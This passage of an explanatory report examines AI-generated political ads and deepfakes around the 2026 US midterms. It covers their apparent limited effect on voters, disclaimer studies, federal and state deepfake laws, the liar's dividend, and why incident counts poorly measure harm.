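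### After the vote

Talarico won, and Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI advertisements, lost seats up and down the ballot. Javaid's main conclusion is that the advertisements didn't sway voters. The Republican strategists she interviewed said campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

The results count against any claim that AI advertising can easily decide an election, but they don't rule out a small effect. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and Massie might have lost even without them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the advertisements.

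The advertisements may also have put some voters off. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested real and fake videos with AI disclaimers. When the disclaimer was noticeable, voters paid closer attention but trusted the content less and were less receptive to the message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Reuters that disclaimers don't stop false advertisements from persuading people. Both could be right if a label makes an advertisement less persuasive but not ineffective, though a label in tiny letters may not weaken it at all.

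### The rules for AI advertisements

No federal law specifically regulated AI in political advertisements during the midterms. Congress had several proposals before it:

- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban knowingly using AI audio or video of a federal candidate to deceive voters or raise money, and which had stalled in committee;
- the AI Ads Act, introduced on 27 July, which would extend an existing ban on fraudulently posing as a campaign to cover AI content, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026);
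- a proposal of October from Representative Shontel Brown, which would require a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated or altered recordings of candidates.

By Solender's count in October, four states prohibited certain deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more required some form of disclosure. Georgia did neither, so a Republican group that ran AI videos there of Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments didn't have to disclose the AI. In Michigan, an advertisement that showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a "Death to America" card included written and spoken disclosures.

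Most of these laws apply only for a period of 30 to 120 days before an election, as Gueorguieva and colleagues found, and this leaves a large gap. The Talarico advertisement appeared 237 days before the general election, so a typical law wouldn't have applied to it, and most of the laws exempt labelled material anyway. Whom the laws cover is also uncertain. Reuters reports that many apply only to campaigns, whereas Gueorguieva and colleagues describe them as applying to the general public too. There has been almost no litigation to settle such questions.

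Gueorguieva and colleagues also checked whether candidates in states with these laws used less AI. They found modestly less use in federal races and no difference in state and local ones. These results don't show whether the laws prevent deepfakes, because the laws mainly cover "materially deceptive" material, while the detectors counted every kind of AI content, including website text such as a candidate's chatbot-written biography, which the laws don't prohibit.

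### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help politicians who have done something embarrassing, by letting them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This advantage, called the liar's dividend, is available to anyone whose audience knows that deepfakes are possible, even if nobody has made one of the event. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, considers this a bigger danger than people falling for fakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

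Trump has suggested that real images were made with AI. In September 2025, a video spread of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Trump told reporters that it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already told the press that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He then joked that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. A year earlier, he had claimed that Kamala Harris used AI to invent the crowd at a Detroit rally, which thousands of people had attended and news agencies had photographed.

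Neither denial shows that the tactic works. Schiff, with Kaylyn Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal and then read an invented response from the politician. Calling the story misinformation won back some support, more than apologising or staying silent did. This worked when participants had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had seen video of it.

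That was reassuring at the time, but the experiments came before realistic AI video was common. Calling a video fake was a fairly far-fetched claim for a politician in 2021 but an ordinary one by 2026. Roughly 22 percent of Amacher's participants called a real video a deepfake without any politician suggesting it, although the researchers had just raised the possibility. Party loyalty can add to the doubt. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

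Deepfake counts don't measure the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gets from dismissing a real recording as fake. If a news report repeated the denial and a database accepted it, the recording could even be counted as a deepfake.

### Whether more incidents mean more harm

A fake's effect on an election depends on how many voters see it, how many of them change their minds and how long the change lasts. A count of incidents measures none of these. The differences between individual fakes are enormous, and some of the most serious would add nothing to a count of serving officials:

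| Fake | Officials it could add | Reported reach or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Massie in a "throuple" | 3 | Television campaign before a primary he lost |
| Jeffries in a sombrero | 2 | 19,400 reshares of Trump's post |
| Storm-1516 accusations against Talarico | 0 | 1.3 million views of one post |
| Matryoshka celebrity videos | 0 | Up to 200,000 views in an hour, mostly fake |
| Biden robocall | 0 | About 5,000 calls |
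| Arup video call | 0 | About $25 million stolen |

Researchers who search social media directly find the same pattern. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* found that most of the fakes came from accounts with few followers and reached small audiences. Highly realistic fabrications were rare but drew more engagement than most other political categories. Wack and colleagues found that most political deepfakes aren't meant to mislead. One politician could therefore have dozens of entries that hardly anyone saw or believed, while another had a single convincing fake in the last week of a close race.

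A high total might even come with less damage per fake. In Hameleers's experiment, people who already disliked a politician barely changed their opinion, and few Americans are still undecided about Trump. One realistic fake could plausibly hurt a little-known House candidate more than another fake of Trump would hurt him. Ranking officials by harm would require data on each fake's audience, what viewers believed and how the people involved were harmed. Nobody has collected that information for most of the 156 cases.
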